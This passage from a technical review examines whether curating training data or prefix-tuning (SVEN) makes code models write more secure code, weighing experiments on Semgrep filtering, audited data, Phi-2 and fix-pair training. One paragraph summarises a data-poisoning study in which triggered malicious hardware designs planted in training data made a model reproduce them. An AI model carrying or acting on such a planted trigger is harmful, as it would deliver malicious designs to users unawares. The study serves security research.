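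Some of the security findings are also debatable. In the paper's example, the task is to hash a vehicle's listing number and store the result in a table column. The model tuned on the full set used MD5, which Semgrep reported as weak cryptography, while the model tuned on the cleaned set used SHA-256. MD5 is a serious flaw in a password system, but it may be harmless for labelling cars. The example still shows that the training data affected the choice of hash, since the cleaned set no longer contained the uses of MD5 that Semgrep could recognise.

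### Limits of the experiment

The experiment used Semgrep both to choose which functions to delete and to check the output of both models, so the results cannot show whether flaws that Semgrep's rules don't cover also became less common. It included no second analyser or attack on the running code to detect such flaws.

Improta and colleagues checked how often Semgrep's warnings were justified. Two of them inspected 400 randomly chosen findings, and a third settled the 2.25 per cent on which they disagreed. They judged 391 of the findings (97.75 per cent) to be correct, which is good evidence that the filter deleted few functions by mistake. The check didn't measure how many flaws Semgrep missed, because the sample contained only code that Semgrep had flagged. The sample also covered all categories together, so the accuracy of the security rules alone could be lower.

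The researchers deleted every kind of low-quality function at once, along with code that had syntax errors. Security was a reason for deleting only about 44,000 of the 256,976 functions. Without a third model trained on a set that lacked only those 44,000, the experiment cannot show whether security findings fell because of their removal or because of the higher overall quality of the remaining code. Careless programmers may make both security and quality mistakes, in which case deleting their low-quality code would also remove some vulnerabilities that Semgrep had missed.

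The secure functions may also not work. HumanEval measured correctness on one set of problems, and Semgrep measured security on another that had no unit tests, so the experiment can't provide a secure-pass@k score. The two models' equal HumanEval scores make it unlikely that the second model avoided Semgrep findings by writing useless code, but they don't rule this out for the minority of prompts where security matters.

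Only the fine-tuning data was clean. At no more than 1,024 tokens per example, the 4.4 million functions contain at most 4.5 billion tokens, less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the 2 trillion used in pretraining. This small amount of later training had a surprisingly clear effect. But the second model's code still had about 2,760 security findings, even though the same rules had found none in the functions used for fine-tuning. Those flaws must come from earlier training, or from the model combining harmless pieces of code in a harmful way, as Sandoval and colleagues warned.

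Improta and colleagues compared results for only one model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and one language, Python, and they say their findings hold only for this setting. A larger model might learn less from fine-tuning, or might already be better at telling secure from insecure code before it. In C, where many serious flaws involve memory, a filter that checks one function at a time could miss more of them.

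### Known vulnerabilities in The Stack

Semgrep's rules describe general patterns, but Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, looked for individual vulnerabilities that programmers had already found and fixed. They traced files from The Stack v2, a newer and larger version of the dataset, through World of Code, an archive of the version histories of nearly all public open-source projects. They treated a file as vulnerable if it had a later version and the note describing the change mentioned a CVE number, the identifier of a publicly catalogued vulnerability.

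They found 19,944 such files, linked to 6,947 different CVE numbers, in the smallest and most heavily cleaned edition of the dataset, which has about 87 million files. That is about one file in 4,400, far below the 1 per cent of functions in which Semgrep found a security problem. The two figures are hard to compare, since most insecure code never receives a CVE number and many programmers who fix a vulnerability don't mention the number. The method can also overcount, because one change may fix a vulnerability in one file and make unrelated edits in others.

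Jahanshahi and Mockus's count is more useful as evidence of how the dataset was curated than as an estimate of how much of it is insecure. The builders of The Stack v2 had removed duplicates and filtered the files, but they left in thousands of vulnerable versions for which a fix was already public. Half of the updates that Jahanshahi and Mockus traced dated from June 2020 or earlier, well before the dataset was created in 2024. A dataset builder could replace these files with their newer versions with little effort and without losing any examples. This would not help with code that nobody has revised, and more than half of the files in the dataset had never changed since their creation.

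Jahanshahi and Mockus did not train a model on the updated files. They acknowledge that they assumed a link between flaws in a dataset and flaws in a model's output, and that this link still lacked direct empirical evidence. The experiment by Improta and colleagues provides some evidence for it, at least for fine-tuning.

### Repair instead of deletion

Repairing a flawed function instead of deleting it keeps an example of its task in the training data. In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested repair on code smells, which are signs of poor design such as unclear names or very long parameter lists. They used a language model to rewrite the Python part of CodeSearchNet, a collection of about 450,000 functions with descriptions, and removed 91.6 per cent of the smells. Two models produced about 80 per cent fewer smells after fine-tuning on the cleaned functions.

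None of the ten smells that Xue and colleagues list is a security flaw, so their experiment shows only that repair is workable on a large scale. Repair can also break code. When they ran tests on the repaired code from 50 projects, 91.3 per cent of it was still correct. A security repair that breaks a function would replace an insecure example with one that does not work.

Sonar, the company behind the analyser SonarQube, sells a service that repairs and filters training code for security and quality. *Announcing SonarSweep*, by its chief executive, Shaukat, reports that models fine-tuned on the treated data produced up to 67 per cent fewer vulnerabilities than models fine-tuned on the original data. The tests used 4,442 Java assignments and included models as large as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, which are much larger than the model Improta and colleagues used. However, the 67 per cent figure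 is the best case, and the announcement does not give the results for each model.

A second Sonar post, Tyler's *A technical look at SonarSweep for GPT-OSS-20B*, gives exact figures but has a weaker design. It describes fine-tuning an open OpenAI model on 70,000 treated Java examples. Vulnerabilities fell from 0.41 to 0.24 per 1,000 lines of code, or by about 41 per cent, and pass@1 on a Java benchmark barely changed, from 71.49 to 72.37 per cent. Tyler compares the tuned model only with the base model, and not with one tuned on the same examples before treatment, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the cleaning and how much from extra training on Java. Improta and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on uncleaned code lowered the share of low-quality functions from 7.09 to 5.85 per cent. Sonar also used its own tools both to treat the data and to count the remaining flaws.

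### Security filtering before pretraining

All these experiments cleaned data for fine-tuning. Several developers of open models also run a security check on their pretraining data, but the check is for malware. *The Stack* (2022), which introduced the dataset of that name, raised the concern that models might reproduce malicious code. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a model trained on the dataset, reports that the dataset's builders later removed 654 files that a scanner had marked as unsafe. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that scanning the dataset's successor with the antivirus program ClamAV eliminated 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009 per cent. According to *Granite Code Models* (2024), IBM's developers also used ClamAV on their training data.

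A malware scan does little to filter out insecure code. ClamAV compares files with signatures of known malicious programs, and these don't match a well-meaning programmer's mistakes, such as building a web application's database query by joining strings.

The other common filters select for general code quality. For DeepSeek-Coder, Guo and colleagues first applied rules about line length and the share of letters in a file, which cut the data to 32.8 per cent of its original size. They then used a compiler, a quality model and further rules to remove code with syntax errors, poor readability or poor modularity. They describe no check for vulnerabilities, so the base model that Improta and colleagues used was probably trained on a lot of insecure code. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes newer filters that aim to improve performance by keeping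 code that an existing model predicts well or that a language model rates as educational.

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) traces insecure output to pretraining data and recommends filtering that data for vulnerabilities, among other remedies. *TOSSS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can tell vulnerable code from its fixed version, describes such filtering as difficult at scale and suggests training only on up-to-date versions of open-source projects.

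A non-exhaustive literature search found no controlled experiment that put this advice into practice by pretraining two otherwise identical large code models, one on ordinary data and one on data filtered for vulnerabilities. Pretraining twice would be expensive, but it would show how many of the flaws that survive clean fine-tuning come from pretraining. The closest evidence is a much smaller comparison on CodeSearchNet in *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025).

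## Smaller tests of filtered, audited and textbook-style data

Xia and Alalfi repeated Improta and colleagues' comparison of full and filtered Python data on a smaller scale. Their result is in the same direction, but it depends on a single pair of programs. Other evidence about cleaner data comes from an experiment that mixed audited and unaudited examples and from tests of Phi-2, a model whose developers relied heavily on textbook-style text.

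### Two models and five prompts

The dataset was one of the four files in the Python part of CodeSearchNet. After removing comments and descriptions, Xia and Alalfi ran Bandit on each of the 113,811 functions separately. It flagged 6,965 (6.1 per cent) for problems such as MD5 hashing, hard-coded passwords, SQL queries built from strings and web requests with no time limit. Semgrep had found a security problem in only about 1 per cent of Improta and colleagues' training functions, but the two tools have different rules. Xia and Alalfi had too many warnings to check by hand, and they accept that some of the deleted functions were harmless.

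Xia and Alalfi then fine-tuned two copies of CodeT5, an open model. They trained one on all the functions and the other on the 106,846 that Bandit had not flagged, with the same settings and five passes through the data. CodeT5 had already been pretrained on code, so this again tested clean data only in fine-tuning. To save memory, they cut inputs at 1,024 characters, so some long functions lost their endings.

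For the test, they wrote five short task descriptions, each inviting a well-known weakness. They judged the answers by hand and also ran Bandit on them.

| Task | Tuned on all functions | Tuned on unflagged functions |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a string | Repeated parameter checks, no encryption | Repeated parameter checks, no encryption |
| Check whether a user exists in a database | Inserts the name into the query text | Uses placeholders, with faulty syntax |
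| Run a shell command | Never runs the command | Never runs the command |
| Evaluate an expression | No working evaluation | No working evaluation |
| Load data from a file | Reads JSON, a safe format | Reads JSON, a safe format |

Each model received every prompt three times and gave the same answer each time, so the test produced only ten different programs. Xia and Alalfi rated six of them incorrect and could not judge their security. Both models chose a safe way to load the file, so only the database task showed a difference between them.

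Even there, the better answer is far from working code. The query from the model tuned on unflagged functions repeats the same condition many times, has incorrect quotation marks and supplies no values for the placeholders. The function also returns "true" whenever the query runs without an error, even if the user doesn't exist. Xia and Alalfi rated this answer secure and correctable. They were also generous on the file task, where they counted both answers as correct even though the function from the model tuned on all the data reads the file into one variable and returns another.

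A single difference could easily be due to chance. Xia and Alalfi trained each model once and did not train a third model on data with 6,965 randomly chosen functions removed. Such a model might also have switched to placeholders. In Pearce and colleagues' study, changing one word of a prompt was enough to make Copilot's top suggestion vulnerable. Repeating a prompt doesn't help if the answers never vary, because a model that slightly prefers placeholders then gives the same result as one that almost always uses them. With many varied samples per prompt, Xia and Alalfi could have estimated how far the probability of an insecure query had fallen.

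The experiment also can't show that filtering preserves the ability to write working code, because neither model had much of that ability. Both failed on three of the five tasks. Xia and Alalfi describe the security result as "weak but supporting evidence", which is fairer than the abstract's statement that the curated model produced fewer security issues with comparable correctness.

### Mixing audited and unaudited code

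In a larger experiment, reported in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, an open chat model from Meta, on six combinations of four datasets. They tested the resulting models on their own benchmark, CoV-Eval, which contains the 54 C and Python scenarios from Pearce and colleagues' weakness axis, plus 270 more complex scenarios that GPT-4o derived from them.

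To score the programs, Mou and colleagues built VC-Judge, a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on about 15,000 examples of vulnerability analysis. It classifies whether a program has a given weakness. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 78 per cent of programs for the original scenarios and 74 per cent for the complex ones, compared with 63 and 71 per cent for CodeQL. CodeQL also missed so many flaws that it overstated the security rate by more than 30 percentage points on both sets, while VC-Judge overstated it by about 1 and 6 points. However, VC-Judge's training data included 216 labelled programs from CoV-Eval's completion task, so it might do worse on unfamiliar code.

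Mou and colleagues built the audited dataset with the same process as the complex test scenarios. They generated new unfinished programs, completed them and kept 1,200 that VC-Judge classified as free of the target weakness. They then used GPT-4o to help write instructions for these programs, which gave 2,400 training examples. The unaudited code was CodeAlpaca, a public set of 20,000 coding instructions with answers. The other two datasets were 400 vulnerability-detection examples from BigVul, a collection of flawed C and C++ code, and 8,000 general instructions from Alpaca.

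| Training data added to Llama-2-7B-chat | Original scenarios | Complex scenarios | Repair | CyberSecEval | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 58.9 | 43.0 | 23.4 | 14.5 |
| Audited code | 63.0 | 76.3 | 24.5 | 26.3 | 16.0 |
| Audited code, detection | 64.8 | 76.7 | 32.9 | 35.4 | 16.7 |
| Audited code, detection, general | 59.3 | 74.4 | 36.1 | 37.7 | 14.9 |
| Unaudited code | 40.7 | 49.6 | 6.1 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
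| Unaudited and audited code | 53.7 | 74.8 | 11.7 | 29.7 | 18.8 |
| Unaudited and audited code, detection | 59.3 | 75.2 | 31.5 | 29.7 | 17.1 |

All scores are percentages. The two scenario columns give the share of programs in which VC-Judge found no target weakness. Unlike the usual security rate, this share includes programs that don't compile. The repair column gives the share of 477 vulnerable programs that the model fixed when told the type of weakness. CyberSecEval is a separate security benchmark from Meta.

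On the complex scenarios, training on audited code raised the number of secure programs from 159 to 206 out of 270, while training on unaudited code lowered it from 159 to 134. Mou and colleagues conclude that code data without a rigorous security review may make a model's output less secure. This is plausible because CodeAlpaca's answers were never selected for security, but a fall of 25 programs is modest evidence. Each model wrote only one program per scenario, and many of the scenarios are variations on the same original, with a fall of just one program on the 54 original scenarios.

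The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the audit, because the unaudited set was more than eight times as large as the audited one and came from a different source. The audited programs also resembled the test, since the same method produced both, and Mou and colleagues label CoV-Eval "in-domain" for this experiment. A fairer control would have used the same generated programs before VC-Judge removed the insecure ones. VC-Judge also scored the output after selecting the training programs, the same weakness as in Improta and colleagues' use of Semgrep.

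CyberSecEval could have provided an outside check, but Mou and colleagues do not define the score they report. If a higher score means safer code, unaudited data improved security on this benchmark more than audited data alone did. If a higher score means more insecure code, every mixture made the model less secure, including those with audited data. Neither interpretation is consistent with the claim that audited data raises security and unaudited data lowers it.

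Security can also improve after tuning on ordinary code data. He, Vero and colleagues, who developed SafeCoder, instruction-tuned six models on standard datasets without security examples, and the security rate rose for all six, by 3 to 10 percentage points. These six were pretrained models, whereas Llama-2-7B-chat had already been instruction-tuned, which may explain some of the difference. Together, the results show that unaudited data lowered security in at least one setting, but they do not show that it usually does.

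The mixtures had some side effects. Tuning on audited code alone cut the repair score from 43 to 25 per cent, and tuning on unaudited code cut it to 6. Adding the 400 detection examples recovered much of the loss, and Mou and colleagues suggest that these examples gave the model some knowledge of vulnerabilities. Unaudited code produced the largest gain on HumanEval, from 14.5 to 20.3 per cent. Audited code added only 1.5 points, or two or three of the 164 problems. CoV-Eval has no unit tests, so the experiment did not measure how many of the secure programs also worked.

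### Phi-2 and textbook-style data

Another way to avoid the flaws of public repositories is to train on less code from them. Textbook-style data consists of explanations, examples and exercises that a language model writes to teach a subject. Microsoft trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of synthetic textbook-style data and web pages selected for their educational value. Microsoft aimed to make a small model more capable and did not select the data for security.

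Training on textbook-style data could make a model's code more or less secure. A worked example may be tidier than the average repository file and more likely to follow current practice. But teaching examples often leave out input checks to keep the code short, and a model that writes insecure programs can also write insecure exercises. The next model trained on that synthetic text would then learn the same insecure patterns.

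He, Vero and colleagues tested six models, including Phi-2, on SafeCoder's 60 scenarios. The table gives the results before instruction tuning.

| Base model | Parameters | Security rate | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 67.1% | 51.2% |
| StarCoder-3B | 3 billion | 60.3% | 21.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 7 billion | 57.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 7 billion | 55.8% | 13.4% |
| StarCoder-1B | 1 billion | 55.6% | 14.9% |
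| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 27.2% |

Phi-2 was more secure than each of the other models by 7 to 12 percentage points. This is consistent with textbook-style data containing fewer insecure patterns, but the models also differ in size, developer, amount of training data and the share of that data that was code. Even StarCoder-1B and StarCoder-3B, two sizes in the same family, were almost 5 points apart. Because Phi-2 was the only textbook-trained model in the group, the effect of its data cannot be separated from its other differences.

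Phi-2's security result may reflect its general programming ability, since it solved far more HumanEval problems than any of the other models. Among the other five, however, ability and security were not closely related. CodeLlama-7B scored almost twice as high as StarCoder-1B on HumanEval, but its security rate was only 1.4 points higher. None of the five came near Phi-2's HumanEval score, so they provide little evidence about how ability affects security at that level. The textbook-style data may also have improved Phi-2's security indirectly, by increasing its programming ability, even if the data did not contain fewer vulnerabilities.

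Phi-2's lead also shrank after ordinary instruction tuning, when 69.9 per cent of its programs were secure, compared with 68.3 per cent of StarCoder-3B's. He, Vero and colleagues tested four of the tuned models on 15 more scenarios covering other weaknesses. Phi-2 was again the most secure, at 63.3 per cent, followed by StarCoder-1B at 61.4. Even if its training data helped, about a third of Phi-2's programs in the main test were still insecure.

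A direct test would pretrain two models of the same design on equal amounts of data, one on textbook-style code and the other on repository code, then give both the same security tasks with unit tests. Researchers have already used a similar approach to study correctness. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretraining experiment in which researchers removed code that failed to compile but kept the model design, amount of data and training settings fixed. The resulting model wrote correct programs more often.

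### How often researchers have tested the link

He, Zhang and colleagues (not the SafeCoder team) reviewed 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code. Of these, 27 examine the security of generated code and 13 examine security flaws in training data. Ten link vulnerable training examples to insecure output, but most of the ten provide only indirect evidence. For example, the Codex report, the studies by Pearce, Perry, Sandoval and their colleagues, and Jahanshahi and Mockus's search of The Stack v2 did not compare models trained with and without insecure code. None of the ten papers tests a textbook-style corpus.

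The review describes only one training experiment among these papers, and it is a deliberate attack. Researchers added malicious hardware designs to a model's training data, each with a trigger. When the trigger appeared in a prompt, the model reproduced the malicious design. This is good evidence that particular training examples can cause insecure output. But the researchers designed the examples to have this effect, so the experiment does not measure how much harm ordinary mistakes do when scattered through millions of files.

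The review understates how much experimental work exists. It cites neither Xia and Alalfi nor Mou and colleagues, and its account of this link omits Improta and colleagues' security results, although it uses their results on syntax errors elsewhere. These three papers add fine-tuning experiments on insecure code that nobody planted. Only Improta and colleagues both ran a large test and made a comparison in which filtering was the main difference.

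Sonar's results for SonarSweep add little to this evidence. Besides the fall of up to 67 per cent in vulnerabilities, Shaukat reports up to 42 per cent fewer bugs and code that worked as well as before, but names no benchmark and gives no scores for the last claim. The announcement also omits the number of vulnerabilities, so the fall could mean 300 fewer or two. These figures are a vendor's claim, and are weaker evidence than an experiment whose methods and results others can examine.

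### Comparing curation with targeted tuning

None of these experiments directly compares data curation with targeted tuning on one base model. Mou and colleagues came closest. When they added just 2,400 audited examples to the 20,000 unaudited ones, the score on the complex scenarios rose from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent, almost as high as with audited code alone. But they did not train a model on CodeAlpaca with its insecure answers removed, so their results do not show whether cleaning the data would have worked as well as adding to it.

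A full comparison would need four versions of the same base model:

- one tuned on ordinary data
- one tuned on a cleaned version of that data
- one tuned on the ordinary data plus security examples
- one tuned on the cleaned data plus security examples

The fourth version would show whether the benefits of the two remedies add up or overlap. All four would have to answer the same prompts, and their answers would have to be evaluated with unit tests and a security check that had not been used to prepare the data.

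Results from separate studies cannot establish whether cleaning fine-tuning data or adding security examples would work better on the same model and tasks. In Improta and colleagues' experiment, cleaning the fine-tuning data reduced security findings by about 45 per cent. In He, Vero and colleagues' tests, adding SafeCoder's security examples to StarCoder-1B's instruction data reduced the share of insecure programs from 37.1 to 7.9 per cent, a fall of about 79 per cent. The two studies used different models, analysers and tasks. Improta and colleagues mostly used everyday prompts, while SafeCoder was tested on scenarios likely to elicit weaknesses that its training examples also cover.

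Data curation and targeted tuning are also hard to separate in practice, because targeted tuning depends on well-curated examples. SVEN learns from pairs of code samples, one vulnerable and the other its repaired version. He, Zhang and colleagues note that SVEN's manually checked pairs gave better security and functional correctness than an uncurated set about 19 times as large.

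## SVEN: steering a frozen model with a learned prefix

SVEN leaves a model's weights unchanged and adds a prefix, a short sequence of learned numbers that influences everything the model writes. He and Vechev trained the prefix on 803 fix pairs, each containing the vulnerable and repaired versions of the same function. With the prefix, the security rate of their main test model rose from 59.1 to 92.3 per cent.

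### Adding a prefix to a frozen model

SVEN uses prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021). Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute and store a set of numbers for each token at every layer. A mechanism called attention uses the stored numbers from earlier tokens to compute the probabilities of later ones, which is how a prompt affects the output. In Li and Liang's example, putting "Barack" in the prompt makes the model more likely to generate "Obama" next.

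Prefix-tuning puts extra sets of numbers at the start of this store, as if a few more tokens had come before the prompt. These "virtual tokens" don't correspond to any words and can take any values, so training can adjust them in small steps, as it normally adjusts weights, while the model's weights stay frozen.

The main test model was CodeGen-2.7B, an open code model from Salesforce with 2.7 billion parameters. Its prefix is eight virtual tokens long and adds roughly 2.5 million parameters, an increase of about 0.09 per cent. Training took about an hour. A user can attach or remove the prefix at any time, but it works only with the model it was trained for. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes having to train separately for each new model family as a basic constraint of tuning methods.

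Prefix-tuning suits security because reliable fix pairs are scarce. Li and Liang found that, with few training examples, prefix-tuning gave better results on average than adjusting all the weights. With large training sets, it did about as well at turning tables of data into sentences and slightly worse at summarising news articles.

A prefix probably can't teach a model much that is new. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins with many different biases. A prefix of six virtual tokens adapted a network almost perfectly to one particular coin. No prefix could fully adapt it to a mixture of two coins, but adjusting the weights could. Genewein and colleagues also cite earlier findings that prefixes bring out skills a model already has but do not add new ones. Coin flips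 are far simpler than programs, but if the same limit applies to code, SVEN works mainly by making safe patterns the model learned in pretraining more likely.

### Marking the code that a fix changed

He and Vechev illustrate the training with a fix for cross-site scripting (CWE-79). A Python function reads some content that an untrusted user may have written and converts it to HTML for a web page. The fix changes one line:

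```python
# Vulnerable
content = await self.content

# Fixed
content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)
```

The `escape` function neutralises any script hidden in the content. The next line, which does the conversion, is the same in both versions.

Only the changed code makes one version secure and the other vulnerable, so SVEN uses a loss mask to treat it differently from the rest of the function. The mask gives each token a 1 if it belongs to the change and a 0 otherwise. In the fixed version, it marks only the characters the programmer added (the call to `markupsafe.escape` and its closing bracket). In the vulnerable version, it marks the whole line.

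The rules differ because many fixes only add code. If the mask marked single characters in both versions, this vulnerable version would have no 1s, and the prefix would learn nothing from it. Marking the whole line is less precise, since `content =` is harmless and appears in both versions. He and Vechev compared this mixed rule with marking characters in both versions, lines in both versions, or the entire program. The mixed rule worked best, and marking the entire program worked worst.

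### The three losses

Training produces one prefix for secure code and another for vulnerable code. Generating secure code requires only the first, but one of the training losses is calculated using both.

Let $x$ be a training program with $T$ tokens, and let $x_{<t}$ again be the tokens before $x_t$. The label $c$ is either "secure" or "vulnerable", and $\bar{c}$ is the opposite label. The frozen model computes probabilities $P_c$ with the prefix for $c$ and $P_0$ with no prefix. The mask value $m_t$ is 1 if $x_t$ is marked and 0 otherwise.

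The language-modelling loss is the ordinary training loss, restricted to the marked tokens:

$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log P_c(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

For the fixed version of the web page function, this loss trains the secure prefix to make the call to `markupsafe.escape` more likely. For the vulnerable version, it trains the opposite prefix to make the unprotected line more likely.

The contrastive loss compares the two prefixes on the same tokens:

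$$L_{\text{CT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \frac{P_c(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P_c(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + P_{\bar{c}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

This loss trains the secure prefix on vulnerable code as well as secure code. On the unprotected line, $c$ is "vulnerable", so the loss falls as the line becomes less likely under the secure prefix relative to the vulnerable prefix. The loss also falls as the call to `markupsafe.escape` becomes more likely under the secure prefix, again relative to the vulnerable one.

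If both prefixes give a token of the escape call a probability of 0.3, the fraction is 0.5 and the contrastive loss for this token is 0.69. If the opposite prefix's probability drops to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29. The contrastive loss would also be 0.29 if the probabilities were 0.03 and 0.01, but the model would then hardly ever write the call. The language-modelling loss prevents this, because it rises from 1.2 to 3.5 when the secure prefix's probability drops from 0.3 to 0.03.

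He and Vechev took the contrastive loss from work on steering the sentiment or topic of ordinary text. In *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023), contrastive training raised a relevance score from 71.9 to 78.7 for sentiment, but only from 84.8 to 85.8 for topic.

The third loss preserves the model's ability to write working code. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

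$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-m_t) \sum_{v} P_c(v \mid x_{<t}) \log \frac{P_c(v \mid x_{<t})}{P_0(v \mid x_{<t})}.$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ the model could write at that position, and it is zero when the prefix leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the base model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the prefix changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.31. The factor $1-m_t$ limits the loss to unmarked tokens. In the example, the loss keeps the line that converts the content to HTML about as likely as before.

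The total is a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + w_{\text{CT}} L_{\text{CT}} + w_{\text{KL}} L_{\text{KL}}.$$

For CodeGen-2.7B, He and Vechev set the contrastive weight $w_{\text{CT}}$ to 4 and the KL weight $w_{\text{KL}}$ to 1.6. The KL loss never applies to the same token as the other two losses, but it still competes with them because the same few virtual tokens affect the whole program.

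### Choosing 803 fix pairs

He and Vechev used three public datasets of commits, the recorded changes to a software project. CrossVul and Big-Vul were built from public records of known vulnerabilities and contain mostly C and C++. VUDENC contains Python commits whose messages match security keywords.

Many of these commits were unsuitable. VUDENC listed one as a fix for path traversal because its message contained "path" and "fix", but the commit only changed a directory name. Another fixed a vulnerability but also reorganised unrelated code. A third used a bounds check that exists only in tcpdump, a network analysis program, so it would teach a model little about other software. He and Vechev checked the commits by hand, extracted the real fixes and left out cases like these.

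SVEN's dataset covers nine weaknesses, all from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. Each had more than 40 usable fixes and a way to check generated code automatically. The 803 pairs contain 1,606 functions, 846 in C or C++ and 760 in Python. Nine-tenths were used for training and the rest for validation.

In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) independently checked 50 of the functions labelled vulnerable in SVEN's dataset and judged 94 per cent of the labels correct. They cite much lower accuracy for two of its source datasets, 47.8 per cent for CrossVul and 25 per cent for Big-Vul.

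The share of Big-Vul labels judged correct depends on the definition of a correct label. *DiverseVul* (2023), which also reports 25 per cent, counts a label as wrong if the flaw cannot be recognised from the labelled function alone. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) requires only that the function be relevant to the reported vulnerability, and finds 54.3 per cent correct. The stricter definition suits SVEN better because SVEN learns from one function at a time.

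Checking by hand also kept the dataset small. *CleanVul* (2024) later used a language model to select fixes automatically, and reports 8,198 functions with 90.6 per cent of labels correct. A method like SVEN might therefore now need less manual work.

### Security results

He and Vechev adapted the test's 18 scenarios, two for each weakness, from Pearce and colleagues' Copilot study. They sampled at temperature 0.4 and averaged the results of ten runs. The overall security rate is the average over scenarios. The table's rates for single weaknesses are calculated from the paper's program counts.

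| Weakness | Fix pairs | Main language | CodeGen-2.7B | With SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 204 | Python | 81% | 100% |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 145 | C/C++ | 81% | over 99% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 106 | Python | 15% | 97% |
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | 78 | C/C++ | 15% | 70% |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 64 | C/C++ | 96% | 90% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 57 | Python | 78% | 95% |
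| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 56 | C/C++ | 67% | 89% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 50 | Python | 20% | 99% |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 43 | C/C++ | 79% | 90% |
| All nine | 803 | | 59.1% | 92.3% |

The largest gains were for command injection and cross-site scripting, where a standard function or a safer call usually removes the flaw. Fifty fix pairs were enough to bring the security rate for cross-site scripting close to 100 per cent. Null pointer dereference became much less common but still occurred often. In one of its scenarios, the base model wrote no secure programs, and SVEN raised the security rate to only about half. Use after free became slightly more common because the security rate in one scenario fell by 11 percentage points.

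Some of these rates are based on very few programs because He and Vechev discarded duplicates. One scenario for out-of-bounds reads produced only about five different valid programs per run. The researchers also dropped a null pointer scenario in which the models always wrote insecure code. If SVEN had scored zero there too, its average would have been about 87 per cent.

SVEN also worked on smaller and larger versions of CodeGen, with 350 million and 6.1 billion parameters. In both, it raised the share of secure programs from about 60 per cent to above 85 per cent. Lower temperatures made the results more secure. At a temperature of 0.1, CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN wrote only secure programs in 16 of the 18 scenarios.

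The prefix also made the model less sensitive to changes in its prompt. He and Vechev adapted the 17 SQL prompts that had given varied results with Copilot, and SVEN's security rate was 100 per cent on every one. This is strong evidence of the effect for SQL injection, but a quarter of the training pairs covered that weakness, and He and Vechev did not run the same test on other weaknesses.

### The cost in working code

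He and Vechev measured function on HumanEval, with these results:

| Model | pass@1, base | pass@1, SVEN | pass@10, base | pass@10, SVEN | pass@100, base | pass@100, SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 6.7% | 6.0% | 11.0% | 10.4% | 18.6% | 19.3% |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 14.0% | 11.7% | 26.0% | 24.7% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 18.6% | 16.9% | 29.7% | 29.4% | 52.2% | 50.9% |

He and Vechev describe the reductions as slight and acceptable, but CodeGen-2.7B's pass@1 fell from 14.0 to 11.7 per cent, a loss of about one in six correct first attempts. The losses at pass@10 and pass@100 are smaller, but a programmer who looks at only one suggestion would notice the fall in pass@1 most.

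The loss weights determine how much functional correctness the user gives up for security. When He and Vechev raised the contrastive weight from 0.25 to 4, security improved and pass@10 hardly changed. Above 4, security stayed high but the model wrote much less working code. Raising the KL weight from 0.1 towards 1.6 restored functional correctness with little loss of security, but higher values kept the prefix so close to the base model that security fell. The best KL weight also differs between models, with CodeGen-6.1B needing 2.0 and two models from other families needing 3.2.

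Those two models were InCoder (6.7 billion parameters) and SantaCoder (1.3 billion). SVEN made both more secure. The test left out three C and C++ weaknesses because SantaCoder's programs often failed to compile. SVEN does not always lower pass@1, which rose from 15.7 to 16.8 per cent for InCoder and fell from 13.8 to 13.2 per cent for SantaCoder.

The security scenarios had no unit tests, so these scores don't show whether the secure programs worked. The KL loss doesn't guarantee that they did. He and Vechev acknowledge that staying close to the base model's token probabilities is only an indirect way to preserve function, and they suggest training on unit test results instead. Fu, Baker and colleagues later tested security and function on the same programs and got much less favourable results for SVEN.

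### Curated against uncurated pairs

To test whether the manual selection was worth the effort, He and Vechev trained a second version of SVEN for CodeGen-2.7B, with the same settings, on every pair of functions changed in the commits of the three source datasets. This larger set had 15,207 pairs, about 19 times as many as the curated set, and included all 803 curated pairs. The version trained on it was worse at both security and functional correctness, so SVEN's success depended on data curation as well as tuning.

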